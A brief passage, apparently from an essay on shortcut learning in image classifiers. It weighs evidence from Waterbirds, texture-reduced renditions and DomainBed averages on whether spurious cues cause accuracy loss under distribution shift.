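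The corrections have worked best where researchers knew the cue, had examples that contradicted it, and could see that the core feature was enough to give the right answer. Their success on Waterbirds is strong evidence that the cue caused most of the loss in accuracy there. The clearest counterexample is the renditions, where the networks relied less on texture and still failed. DomainBed's average falls between these cases and can't establish the cause, because a method that leaves a known colour cue in place can't show that an unknown one was harmless.
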